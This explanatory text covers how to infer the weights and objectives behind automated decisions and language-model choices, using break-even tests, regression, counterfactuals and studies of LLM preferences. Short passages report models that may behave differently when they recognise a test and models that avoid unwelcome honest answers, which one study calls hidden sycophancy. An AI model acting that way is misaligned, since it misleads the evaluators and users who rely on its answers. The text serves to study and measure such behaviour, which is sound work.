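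Another rule rejects any route with a safety rating below 70 and chooses the most efficient of the rest. Under this rule, the system switches from route P to the rival as soon as the rival's efficiency passes 50, because both routes meet the safety minimum and route P's extra safety has no effect. If the rival's safety rating is 69, the system never switches, however efficient the rival is.

The breakdowns of these two systems looked much the same. For the route with S = 91 and E = 80, safety's share was 12% under the weighted rule and 10% under the rule with a minimum. Repeating the break-even test at several safety levels makes the difference obvious:

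| Rival's safety rating | Weighted rule switches when *E* passes | Rule with a minimum switches when *E* passes |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 70 | 50 |
| 80 | 90 | 50 |
| 75 | never (would need 110) | 50 |
| 70 | never (would need 130) | 50 |
| 69 | never (would need 134) | never |

A system may fail to switch routes even if it has no constraint. At a safety rating of 69, neither system picks the rival, but the weighted rule would if efficiency ratings could go above 100. The tester can tell the two systems apart at that safety rating by starting from a weaker route. If P has S = 75 and E = 10, its weighted total is 62, and under the weighted rule a rival with S = 69 wins once its efficiency passes 34. The system with a minimum safety rating still never picks the rival.

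The test needs few trials if the system switches only once as efficiency rises. The tester can try the middle of the range, discard the half that can't contain the switch, and repeat. Seven comparisons locate the switch to within one point on a scale of 100. The result also reflects any threshold or minimum that engineers have added outside the model.

### Prices for waiting, walking and pain

*Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) ran a break-even test on six language models, all since superseded. Each model acted as a user's assistant and accepted or declined money in return for some discomfort, such as a longer wait or an electric shock. The test held the amount of discomfort fixed and varied the payment from €0.10 to €1,000 in 100 steps. Each model answered every offer five times, and the break-even price was the payment at which it accepted half the time.

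The price models required for an extra hour in a waiting room ranged from €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Four models accepted between about €1 and €5 for a shock at half the user's pain tolerance, while GPT-4o required about €149 and Mixtral 8x22B refused every offer up to €1,000. Mixtral also refused €1,000 for a shock at 10% of the user's tolerance, so a constraint seems a more likely explanation than a price above €1,000.

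Some of the models didn't have a single switching point. Most rejected or undervalued money that came with no discomfort in at least one scenario, and some tended to reject round sums such as €10 and €100. A search that halves the range each time could land on one of these sums and continue in the wrong half, which is a good reason to test the whole range at least once.

The wording of the request also changed the prices. When the user spoke in the first person, GPT-4o's price for an hour's wait fell from €5.32 to €2.49. Mixtral's rose from €7.95 to €31.98 when the appointment was with a general practitioner, and Llama 3.3's rose from €0.96 in English to more than €1,000 in Chinese. A doctor's appointment might be a reason to ask for more money, but the language of the request hardly is. A trade-off rate measured on a language model is therefore specific to both the model and the wording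 of the request.

### Fitting weights to many choices

Testing one pair of factors at a time becomes slow when there are many of them, and a system that answers with some randomness has no exact switching point. The statistical version presents many pairs of options that differ in several factors at once and fits a logistic regression to the choices. For two routes A and B, let Δ*S* and Δ*E* be A's safety and efficiency minus B's. The regression estimates

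$$P(\text{system picks A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}, \qquad u = b_0 + b_S\,\Delta S + b_E\,\Delta E$$

The constant *b*₀ accounts for any tendency to pick whichever option comes first. The trade-off rate is *b*_S / *b*_E. If *b*₀ is 0, *b*_S is 0.16 and *b*_E is 0.04, the rate is 4. A route that is 5 points safer and 20 points less efficient is then at the break-even point, with *u* = 0 and a probability of 50%. If the route is only 10 points less efficient, *u* is 0.4 and the probability rises to 60%.

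The coefficients alone also reflect how consistent the system is. A more erratic system might have coefficients of 0.08 and 0.02. It makes the same trade-off but picks the better route less reliably, so comparing 0.16 with 0.08 would wrongly suggest that it cares less about safety. (A system that never deviates from its rule causes the opposite problem, because the best-fitting coefficients grow without limit, and the software has to penalise large values.)

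Each factor should vary independently of the others. The company's three rules for safety and road ratings gave identical totals because the two ratings had always been equal. A tester who includes routes with S = 90 and R = 60 will see which rating the system uses. The same approach can separate the effect of a protected trait from the effects of its proxies. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) describes giving GPT models 10,000 randomly generated immigration cases to decide. The cases varied in nine attributes, including gender, country of origin, education and profession. If the attributes are drawn independently, a preference for certain countries can't be a side effect of differences in education.

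When one factor is a price, the trade-off rate is how much the system would pay for something. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had language models choose between hotel rooms for a user. They combined 480 possible rooms into 240 pairs and calculated what each model would pay for features such as a harbour view. The larger models' choices yielded meaningful prices, generally higher than those from a study of hotel guests. Descriptions of the user moved the prices in the expected direction, up for a business traveller and down for a student. The researchers had to drop four smaller models, which tended to pick the first room whatever it offered or had coefficients implying a preference for higher prices.

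### Checking the fit

Logistic regression will return coefficients even for a system that doesn't trade factors off in this way, so the tester should check whether the coefficients predict choices that weren't used to fit them. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, ran this check on four language models, each in two settings. The models chose between drugs, policies or software products described by four attributes, each rated low, medium or high. Freedman and Toni kept only pairs in which each option was better on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off. They also varied the order of the attributes and swapped the two options.

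The fitted weights predicted 80.4% of the choices on new problems. A rule that weighted all four attributes equally predicted 69.2%, and a rule that counted how many attributes favoured each option predicted 63.4%. When Qwen3-14B chose between policies, the weights were 40% for effectiveness, 22% each for compliance and safety, and 16% for ease of implementation. These are shares of coefficients, so dividing one by another gives a trade-off rate. For example, one level of effectiveness made up for nearly two levels of safety.

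Freedman and Toni also checked the weights in other ways. In some versions of the drug problems, they replaced one attribute with an irrelevant one, either the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. The irrelevant attribute came out as the main reason for a choice in fewer than 2% of cases. They also set one attribute at a time to medium for both options. Setting effectiveness to medium changed 46% of Qwen3-14B's policy choices, more than for any other attribute, which is consistent with the weights.

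Part of the remaining 20% is randomness. When Freedman and Toni presented the same problem in different orders and sampled several answers, two answers to the same problem agreed only 73% of the time on average. No rule based on the attributes alone could predict such choices perfectly. Interactions between attributes could also explain part of the 20%, so Freedman and Toni tried a lookup model that can learn a separate probability for each combination of differences. It predicted 80.6% of choices, which was hardly any improvement. But there were fewer than two training problems per combination on average, so the lookup model could probably have detected only strong interactions.

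Interactions and constraints leave different patterns of error. In the icy road example, the system deducts 20 points only if a route is both icy and steep. A model fitted to a balanced set of routes, with no term for the combination, would deduct about 10 points for ice alone, and so would reject many icy but flat routes that the system accepts. Adding the product of the two factors as a term removes the error.

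A constraint can produce choices that no trade-off rate fits. Under the rule with a minimum safety level of 70, the system makes these two choices:

- It prefers S = 75, E = 60 to S = 95, E = 50. A weighted rule would do this only if its trade-off rate were below 0.5.
- It prefers S = 75, E = 50 to S = 69, E = 100. A weighted rule would do this only if its trade-off rate were above 8.3.

The regression would give a rate somewhere in between, which describes neither choice. Overall accuracy may not reveal the problem. If 5% of routes fall below the minimum and the two ratings are independent, a fit that gave safety no weight would still predict about 95% of the choices. All its errors would be in pairs that include a route below 70, so the tester has to include plenty of unsafe routes and look at where the errors occur.

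### Eighty-seven weights for each judge

The largest application of this approach to language models is *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, September 2026), which studied 21 models acting as judges of which of two answers to a query was better. For each of 50,013 pairs of answers, every judge chose an overall winner and said which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, factual accuracy or warmth. Cao and colleagues asked about each attribute twice, swapping the order of the answers, and counted a judgement only if it stayed the same. They then fitted the equation above to each judge's overall choices, with the 87 attributes in place of the two ratings.

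The weights predicted an average of 82% of held-out choices across the 19 judges in the main analysis, with individual judges ranging from 72% to 87%. Cao and colleagues left out the two smallest models, which chose the second answer about 80% of the time regardless of its content. When weights were fitted separately to two halves of the data, the two sets agreed closely for the same judge, while the average correlation between different judges was 0.61. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

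These differences may have arisen because the judges perceived the attributes differently. The dispatch system is given its safety ratings, but a language model has to assess how clear an answer is from the text. Cao and colleagues therefore refitted all the weights using the majority view of each attribute. The average correlation between judges was 0.58, so differences in perception were not the only cause.

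The individual weights are less certain than the regression's accuracy might suggest, because Cao and colleagues used existing answers and didn't vary the attributes independently. A more detailed answer is usually also longer and more complete, so the regression can weight these attributes in several ways with little loss of accuracy. When Cao and colleagues replaced each judge's weights with those of Qwen3.5-27B, the share of choices predicted correctly fell only from 82.2% to 79.9%. Testing whether a judge rewards length for its own sake would require pairs of answers that differ only in length, which are hard to write.

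The ratios also mean less than they do for routes. The data show only which answer had more of each attribute, not how much more, so a weight twice as large for clarity as for warmth doesn't show how much warmth would make up for a given loss of clarity. Cao and colleagues add that judges may weigh attributes differently from one query to the next, which a single set of weights can't show.

### Where the tests fall short

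Varying factors independently can create cases that would never occur. If a tester varies education and profession separately, some applicants may be surgeons who never finished school. Attribution with independent filling has the same problem, but a tester who changes the inputs directly can see each case and remove the unrealistic ones. Removing them makes the factors correlated again, so the tester has to accept either some unrealistic cases or some uncertainty about which factor matters.

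A system may also behave differently when it is being tested. A language model can do so without recognising the test, since Cedro and colleagues found that an ordinary change of wording was enough to halve a price. A model that did recognise a test could give the answers its developers would like to see. Testers can make the test harder to recognise by taking real cases and changing one factor at a time, especially if they mix the altered cases in with ordinary ones.

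Results hold only for the range tested. A test with safety ratings between 85 and 90 would not reveal a minimum of 70, and a rate of 4 in that range might be 1 or 10 elsewhere. To allow for this, the experiment in *Valuing Time in Silicon* (2025) had GPT-4o rank 13 routes that differed in time and cost, then scaled the costs so that the average price of saving an hour took five values from $9.70 to $48.50. If the fitted value of time changes with the prices on offer, a single figure for it would be misleading.

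The cost depends on how much the tester wants to guarantee. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate it for the question whether a model responds to a factor at all. Suppose the output can change by at most *L* per unit of the factor, and the tester wants to detect any response of size ε within a range δ. With *n* trials at random points in the range, the chance of detecting it in the worst case is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

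Without the limit on steepness, the response could fit into a tiny gap between the trials, and they would miss it. With *L* = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials give a 92% chance of success. But for ten factors that may matter only in combination, Bilodeau and colleagues need roughly 20,000 trials to pass 90%, because the number grows exponentially with the number of factors. The guarantee doesn't cover the rule with a minimum safety level, because its output jumps at 70. Most practical tests use fewer trials. Reusens and colleagues used 240 pairs for each version of the prompt, while the attribute questions in *JudgeProfile* took 182.7 million calls to the models.

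Access to the model is often the bigger obstacle. The delivery company's customer can't enter invented routes, and a loan applicant who submitted fifty invented applications might be accused of fraud. Outsiders usually depend on the company to run the tests or let an auditor run them.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives a person one result of such a test. It describes a change to the factors that would have led to a different decision, ideally the smallest one, for example "the bank would have approved the loan if your income had been £3,000 higher". If *D*(*x*) is the decision for a case *x*, the software looks for the case *x*′ that solves

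$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(x') \ne D(x)$$

where *d* measures the size of the change. Whatever legal standing they have, counterfactuals answer the question that Alice, the refused borrower, is likely to ask, and the bank can check the answer by running the model on the altered application.

Suppose a route with S = 85 and E = 60 lost to route P under the weighted rule, by 80 points to 82. It would have won with slightly more than 10 extra points of efficiency, or slightly more than 2.5 extra points of safety. Together the two counterfactuals give the trade-off rate, since 10 / 2.5 = 4, but neither gives it alone. The software's choice between them depends on *d*. If every point counts the same, the safety change is smaller. If the company considers a point of safety ten times as hard to gain as a point of efficiency, the efficiency change is smaller, and the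 explanation will mention only efficiency.

Counterfactuals are good at exposing a veto. Under the rule with a minimum, a route with S = 69 and E = 80 loses to route P. One more point of safety would reverse the decision, but no increase in efficiency would. Like a breakdown, though, a counterfactual concerns only one case, and each case usually has many counterfactuals. The change it describes to the model's inputs may also be hard to make in practice. For example, an applicant who changes jobs to earn more also loses years of service with the same employer, which the model may penalise.

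### Models simple enough to read

This testing is unnecessary if the model is short enough to read. A reader who has the formula 0.8 *S* + 0.2 *E* can divide one coefficient by the other, and a minimum of 70 would appear in the rule as a condition. Points systems and small decision trees can be read this way, as can additive models with few enough curves to inspect. Reading the model also covers cases that no tester thought to try.

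Weights fitted to an opaque system can be easy to read and still fail to match its decisions. In *JudgeProfile*, the judges departed from their fitted weights in nearly one choice in five. This mismatch can't arise when a company makes its decisions with a readable formula, because the formula is itself the system being explained.

The factors may still be opaque. If a neural network produces the safety rating from traffic videos, the 0.8 shows how much the rating counts but not what goes into it. Readable models also aren't available for every task, since nobody has a short formula that can do what a language model does. For tables of ratings or incomes, a company can train a readable model alongside the opaque one and see how much accuracy it would lose by using the readable one.

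### When attribution is the cheaper first step

Testing a claim about two factors with attribution often takes at least as much computation as changing the inputs directly. In the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, SHAP sampled 500 subsets of factors and 100 reference cases, which can require 50,000 runs of the model to explain one case, while the break-even test took seven comparisons.

Attribution scores become more useful when there are many factors and no definite claim to test, because they can suggest what to test. Fifty factors form 1,225 pairs, and a text or an image may have thousands of components. Integrated Gradients can score every factor at once if a neural network's slopes are available, and Bilodeau and colleagues used only 20 steps along the line.

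A shortlist made this way can leave out something important, such as a factor that happens to be at its average or a veto that the route passed. The tester should therefore draw scores from many cases, including rejected ones, and test any factor the claim mentions, even if its score is low.

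## Stated, designed and revealed objectives

Suppose a tester has shown that the dispatch system gives up four points of efficiency for one point of safety. The customer now knows that the safety rating carries a lot of weight, but not that safety is what the system pursues. A company that cared only about punctuality could also favour safe routes. "Objective" can also mean at least three things:

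- The stated objective is what a system, or the people responsible for it, say it pursues.
- The designed objective is the target or reward that engineers built or trained it to optimise.
- The revealed objective is the set of priorities that best accounts for its choices.

### One system, three objectives

Suppose the delivery company's website says that safety comes first. Its engineers trained the system on past deliveries with a reward of 1 point for each on-time delivery and a penalty of 20 points for each accident that a driver reported. The records came from one winter, when roads with low safety ratings were often icy and therefore slow. In those records, one extra point on each rating had these effects per 1,000 deliveries:

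| | One more point of efficiency | One more point of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from extra on-time deliveries | 5 | 16 |
| Reward from fewer reported accidents | 0 | 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
| Total | 5 | 20 |

In winter, a point of safety earned four times as much reward as a point of efficiency, so the system learned a trade-off rate of 4. In summer, the safe roads are no quicker than the others, and a point of safety earns a reward of only 4, from avoided accidents. A point of efficiency earns 5, so the reward would justify a rate of 4 / 5 = 0.8, but the system keeps the weights it learned in winter.

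The stated and designed objectives differ because the reward lets 21 on-time deliveries outweigh an accident and ignores unreported accidents. The designed and revealed objectives differ in summer, when the system rejects a route that is 2 points less safe and 5 points more efficient, even though that route would earn 17 more points of reward per 1,000 deliveries. The revealed objective is closer to the website's promise than the reward is, though the system will still choose a less safe route if it is efficient enough. This resemblance is an unintended result of the weather and would largely disappear if the engineers retrained the system on summer records.

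### What a factor called "safety" measures

Of the 20 points that safety earned in winter, 16 came from punctuality. The safety rating has a large weight mainly because it predicted which deliveries would arrive on time. If the engineers dropped the accident penalty and retrained the system on the same records, the trade-off rate would fall only from 4 to 16 / 5 = 3.2. An attribution score can't show this, because it depends on how the finished model responds to the rating and not on why the rating was useful in training.

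The label itself may also be wrong. If the company calculates the safety rating from accident reports, a dangerous road where nobody files reports will look safe. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, a study of AI assistants by Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), gives another example of a poor measure. To represent the survey item about responses that "are safe and do not risk harm", they counted phrases that express caution. After they accounted for eleven other text features, the count had almost no association with how safe people found the responses they had chosen (a standardised coefficient of −0.01). A developer who rewarded such phrases under the name "safety" might get a lot of caveats and no gain in perceived or actual safety.

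### From choices to an objective

Someone who infers an objective from a system's choices relies on four premises:

1. The choices forced the system to give up some of one aim for another.
2. No rival objective fits the choices equally well.
3. The choices reflect what the system pursues and not its mistakes.
4. One objective accounts for its choices across different settings.

Choices between routes don't show whether safety or efficiency has priority if the safer route is always the more efficient one too. The same problem arises in a game that Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) used in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. Two players draw on a shared resource, and heavy use lowers the return to both. A player may hold back to protect the resource or only to make more money. Abels and colleagues therefore varied the payoffs, the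 environmental stakes and the partner's behaviour over 500 scenarios per game, so that these aims would often favour different actions.

Even when aims conflict, more than one objective can fit. Ng and Russell made this point in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), which deals with recovering a reward from the behaviour of an agent that maximises it. If the system picks route *a*\* from a set of routes, a reward *R* fits the choice as long as

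$$R(a^*) \ge R(a) \quad \text{for every available route } a$$

A reward of zero for every route always satisfies this condition, because it makes all choices equally good. An analyst can dismiss that answer as useless, but some other objectives that fit the same choices are sensible. In winter, a system whose objective is to avoid accidents and one whose objective is to be on time could pick the same routes every day. A tester can tell them apart by offering roads that are safe but slow. The test can't distinguish objectives that also lead to the same choices on the new roads, although few of these may be plausible.

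### Priorities or mistakes

In summer, the dispatch system keeps choosing safe roads that are no quicker. Every choice it makes is consistent with two explanations. It may weight safety heavily, or it may optimize for punctuality but systematically misclassify low-rated roads as slow.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed how general the difficulty is in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward *R* and a planner *p*, which is whatever turns the reward into choices, well or badly. For any planner one can define a reversed planner that handles each reward as *p* would handle its opposite:

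$$\bar{p}(R) = p(-R), \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \bar{p}(-R) = p(R)$$

A system that always picks the route with the highest value of 0.8 *S* + 0.2 *E* therefore makes the same choices as one whose objective rewards danger and delay but which always picks the worst route by that objective. The choices alone can't rule out the second description, implausible as it is. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule it out either, because an absurd pairing of objective and decision method can be about as simple as the sensible one. An analyst has to assume something about how well the system's choices serve its objective, and the evidence for that assumption must come from somewhere other than the choices.

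The difficulty also affects studies of people. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and analysed the answers of 404 people who had completed at least three sessions. When the same pair of patients came up again, participants changed their answer about 6 to 20% of the time on average. Some people also relied on fewer factors in later sessions. They might have settled on what they thought mattered, or just been tired. Keswani and colleagues couldn't tell which, and describe this as a fundamental limitation of learning preferences from choices alone.

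Analysts of a machine may be able to read its reward and training records, as the dispatch company's engineers can. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) argues that a language model's preferences are easier to inspect than a person's, because analysts can see the mechanism that turns a list of options into a choice. For a one-word answer, they can read the numbers from which the model's software calculates each option's probability, without asking the question hundreds of times. But those numbers only give the choice probabilities more precisely, so a strong tendency to choose safe roads could still come from a priority or from a mistake.

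Abels and colleagues build assumptions about mistakes into the model they fit. A player who contributes little to a shared fund may care little about the partner, look only one round ahead, or discount later benefits. The model therefore estimates the player's priorities together with how consistently it picks the better action, how much it discounts the future, how often it plans only one step ahead, whether it tends to repeat itself, and how often it acts at random. The estimates start from the assumption that players mostly plan ahead and choose well, and depart from it only if the data require it. This assumption is reasonable, but a different one could attribute more of the same behaviour to priorities and less to mistakes.

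### When prediction is enough

An auditor could reply that none of this matters if the fitted weights predict what the system will do next. An insurer that wants to know how often the system will choose a route rated below 70 needs only a good forecast. It makes no difference to the insurer whether the system seeks safety or seeks danger incompetently, because both descriptions give the same forecast for every route.

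The reply is good as long as conditions stay the same, but weaker when the rivals' forecasts differ for untested conditions. An auditor who saw only winter deliveries couldn't tell whether the system would still take the safe roads in summer. Engineers who want to change the system also need to know why it behaves this way. If its preference for safe roads comes from outdated information about delays, new records will remove it, and a company that wants to keep it will have to change the reward. A customer who asks whether the company's claim to put safety first is sincere is asking about people's intentions, and forecasts of routes can't settle that question.

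Forecasts from one setting to another can fail even when both seem to call for the same priorities. Abels and colleagues found that a model fitted to a language model's choices in one game had some predictive value in other games. But a model fitted to answers to preference questions consistently underestimated how much money the language models would secure for themselves in the games.

### General principles and particular choices

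Several studies have compared the principles that language models endorse with their choices in particular cases. For *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions about morality, risk, fairness, reciprocity and other matters, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. They asked each question in ten wordings to find out how often a model endorsed the principle. They then presented specific cases that differed in one respect, such as a person's gender or the number of lives at stake, and measured

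$$D = \bigl|\,P(\text{follows the principle in context}) - P(\text{endorses the principle})\,\bigr|$$

The average difference was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, though both models have since been superseded. A model that endorsed a principle every time and followed it in 63% of cases would have a difference of 0.37. The results varied widely by question, from 0 for Gemini on a question about fairness to 1, the largest possible difference, for GPT-4.1 on a question about risk.

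Not every such difference is an inconsistency. In one case, a self-driving car can avoid five pedestrians by hitting one other person, and in a second version by hitting two. A model that swerves only in the first version may have a trade-off rate somewhere between 2.5 and 5 lives saved for each life lost, which a yes-or-no question about principle can't capture. Another of the general questions is whether people put physical attractiveness before money when choosing partners. This question is about human behaviour, so the model's answer is weak evidence of what it would choose when asked to play a man called Peter.

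The answers a model is allowed to give also affect how closely its stated values match its choices. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for 24 language models. They made one ranking from direct comparisons between values and another from choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When they allowed the answers "equal preference" and "depends" in the direct comparisons but not in the dilemmas, the two rankings became more alike. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When they allowed those answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

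When the models could give a neutral answer in the direct comparisons, between 48% and 100% of their answers were neutral. Some of the gap between principles and behaviour under forced choice therefore comes from weak or absent preferences. Only a forced choice reveals a trade-off, but it also makes a system appear to have a priority even if it has none. Reporting how often a system declines to choose, next to the ranking, would at least warn readers about this.

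### Choices that training doesn't seem to explain

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that the choices Gu and colleagues call revealed preferences were hypothetical, because they had no consequences for the model. In their experiments, 20 language models had to carry out the task they chose. In one experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, which was either tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, or creative, such as inventing metaphors. Most models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, and the difference tended to be larger in more capable models.

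In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. All 20 avoided questions to which an honest answer would probably be unwelcome. Such a question would lose about 86% of the time to an otherwise identical one with the reference level of discomfort. Wang and colleagues regard this as a hidden form of sycophancy, because the model avoids the unwelcome truth without saying anything false.

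Developers presumably don't train models to avoid tedious work, and Wang and colleagues point out that training often rewards doing it. They conclude that training objectives don't easily explain many of the preferences they found. If so, the designed and revealed objectives of these models differ much as those of the dispatch system do in summer. But outsiders rarely know everything a developer rewarded. Someone who knew the dispatch system's reward but had never seen the winter records would be just as puzzled by its preference for safe but slow roads. It is also unclear whether having to complete a task gives a language model a stake in the choice, as payment does for a person in an economics experiment.

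### Preference questions and strategic games

The October 2026 study by Abels and colleagues compares two kinds of choice, so a difference between them can't come from comparing words with actions. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model answered a set of 15 preference tests, most of them adapted from behavioural economics, in which it picked from lists of outcomes. It also played three games of up to five rounds with a partner that followed a fixed rule. In both settings, the researchers estimated the weights in the same formula, shown here without a constant that only sets the scale:

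$$U = \theta_m\bigl[(1-\theta_a)X + \theta_a Y\bigr] - \theta_{eq}\,|X-Y| + \theta_{env}\,E$$

*X* is the model's own money, *Y* is the partner's money and *E* is the effect on the environment. The weight θ_a is the share of the concern for money that goes to the partner's money, and θ_eq is the dislike of inequality.

On the preference tests, all three models weighted their own money and the partner's about equally, and they gave the environment a high weight. In every game, they gave the partner's money almost no weight compared with their own, and they gave the environment less weight than on the tests. In the shared-resource game, all three gave the environment almost no weight.

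Since different weights can lead to the same actions, Abels and colleagues also checked the outcomes in the last round of each game, when a player has no later rounds to plan for. In all nine combinations of model and game, the language model ended up with more money than its answers to the preference tests had predicted. One possible reason is that the game instructions disclosed the partner's rule, so the partner may have seemed less like a person with their own interests. Wang and colleagues' objection about hypothetical choices applies here too, because the tokens had no value outside the games.

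Explicit instructions reduced the difference but didn't remove it. When Abels and colleagues told the models to care only about the environment, the estimated environmental weight should have been 1. It averaged 0.945 on the preference tests, 0.985 in a game about preventing a shared loss, and 0.879 in one about contributing to a common fund. In the game about a shared resource, it averaged only 0.423. A company that tested its system only in the first three settings would probably have concluded that it followed the instruction.

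### Valuations that fit no single objective

A revealed objective is a single function that accounts for a system's choices taken together, and sometimes no such function exists. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six language models a description of a user's tastes and asked for two types of valuation in dollars. The first was the most the user would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. The second was how much the price of one offer would have to change for the user to find it as good as another.

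If *v* is the value of an item and *p* its price, the two types of answer should satisfy

$$\text{price change} = (v_2 - p_2) - (v_1 - p_1)$$

Suppose a model values one room at $200 and another at $260, and the rooms cost $150 and $180. The first is worth $50 more than its price and the second $80 more, so the second could cost $30 more before the user stopped preferring it. If the model's output is instead that the second room's price would have to fall by $10 for the user to prefer it, the model's three answers are inconsistent.

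Ford and colleagues asked 300 questions 15 times each to average out random variation. They then looked for the set of values that best fitted all the answers, allowing each item any value. For five of the models, even the best fit missed the answers by more than chance would explain in all nine groups of questions, and for Qwen 3.6 27B it did so in four. The remaining error averaged between 1.6 and 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and between 19 and 45% for hotels, though the hotel questions had a different structure. In 2 to 12.5% of the comparisons, depending on the model, a model's answers to the two types of question clearly favoured opposite offers.

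An error of a few percent may not matter to someone comparing flights, and people's valuations also change with the wording of a question. The models were judging on a user's behalf, so the results don't directly concern the models' own objectives. They do show that fitted weights can look precise even when they describe no stable set of priorities. A tester can check for this by asking about the same trade-off in two ways before fitting the weights.

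### What people say they value and what they reward

Psychologists have compared people's stated weights with fitted ones for more than fifty years. In a policy-capturing study, participants judge many cases that vary in several factors. Researchers fit weights to the judgements, much as testers do for automated systems, and compare them with the weights the participants report. Chen and colleagues conclude from these studies that people have real but partial insight into their own weights, and that the result depends on how researchers measure it. The stated and fitted weights may differ because people do not know what influenced them, because they judge inconsistently, or because the researcher's factors do not match the qualities they had in mind.

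Chen and colleagues examined that last possibility using a public data set in which 1,396 people rated the importance of several qualities in AI responses, then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. They gave safety an average importance of 80 out of 100 and helpfulness 90. But their ratings of the responses were most strongly associated with length, which the survey hadn't mentioned. A response one standard deviation longer than others to the same prompt scored 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, after allowing for other features and for the model that wrote it. The phrases meant to represent safety added 0.05 points.

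Whether people's stated priorities matched their ratings depended on how Chen and colleagues measured each quality. When they used text features, people who considered a quality more important hardly rewarded it more (0.08 rating points per standard deviation of importance, not distinguishable from zero). When they instead used other participants' opinions of how well each language model did on that quality, the figure rose to 0.93. This effect disappeared when they matched each priority with the wrong quality, so it didn't simply reflect a liking for better models. The weak result with text features therefore isn't enough to conclude that people don't know what they want.

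Concrete requests were more informative about length. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. An auditor who compares a company's statement about "safety" with the weight on a safety rating could make the same mistake as a researcher who counts caution phrases. Before treating a mismatch as evidence of insincerity, the auditor should check that the rating measures what the statement was about.

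### SHAP scores as revealed preferences

At the end of the kidney study, Keswani and colleagues asked participants who had completed all five sessions how much each factor had influenced their choices. They compared these ratings with SHAP importances from models fitted to each person's choices, which they called the participants' "revealed preferences". The ratings and SHAP importances differed most for the participants who had answered most consistently. The researchers think these participants relied on very few factors but reported that more mattered.

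This comparison assumes that the fitted model describes how the person decides, although each model learned from only 60 choices. It also assumes that a SHAP importance is a weight. The second assumption is safer here than usual because the researchers drew most patients' characteristics at random and independently of one another, so correlations between factors don't distort the scores. But if the importances are the usual unsigned averages, they still depend on how widely each factor varied across the cases.

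Applying SHAP to choices between two options also raises a technical difficulty. *Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values* (2022) notes that the direct approach treats each option's characteristics as separate factors. Years on the waiting list would then have two scores, one for each patient, and neither would show how much priority the participant gives to waiting time. A logistic model that uses the difference between the patients avoids this problem, and Keswani and colleagues used the coefficients of such a model elsewhere in the study to measure how difficult each choice was. The ratio of two of those coefficients is a trade-off rate. Participants could also have reported this rate if the researchers had asked how many extra years of life would make up for one year less on the waiting list.

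## When a language model reports its own weights

Researchers can ask a language model what it weighed, just as the kidney study asked its participants. When the delivery company's chatbot picks a route and reports "safety 70%, efficiency 30%", it generates these figures like any other text, one piece at a time, based on the conversation so far and what it learned in training. The chatbot might write 70% because people often say that safety matters most, because the route it just picked is visibly safer, or because the factors that influenced its choice also influenced its report.

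The figures look the same in all these cases. To check them, a tester can first turn them into a prediction. If 70 and 30 are the coefficients of safety and efficiency ratings on the same scale, the chatbot should accept a loss of up to about 2.3 points of efficiency for each point of safety gained. It should turn down a route that is 5 points safer and 15 points less efficient than its rival, because 5 points of safety make up for fewer than 12 points of efficiency. A chatbot that accepted a loss of up to 4 points of efficiency per point of safety would take that route. But if 70 and 30 are contributions to this route's total, the tester can't use them to predict anything about other routes, and a self-report rarely makes clear which kind of figure the chatbot is giving.

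### Weights that nobody could guess

The main problem for such tests is guessing. Most people like large homes and quiet streets, so a language model could list sensible weights for choosing a home without any information about how it chooses. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided this by giving models random preferences. They made up 100 characters, each with one type of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos. The options differ in five attributes, such as a condo's size and ceiling height, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

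They then fine-tuned two 2024 OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples.) The examples contained the options and the character's choice but not the weights. To see what the models had learned, the researchers had them make 50 new choices for each character and used logistic regression to estimate weights from those choices. The estimated weights correlated with the characters' random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

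Plunkett and colleagues gave each model ten more decisions per character and told it to report how heavily it was weighting each attribute without revealing its choice. Every choice and every report was made in a separate conversation, so the models couldn't work out the weights by looking back at their own choices. The researchers compared the average reports with the fitted weights rather than the random ones, because a model that has learned a preference imperfectly should report how it actually chooses.

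| Correlation between reported and fitted weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Instilled preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Instilled preferences, reports by the original models | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Instilled preferences, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
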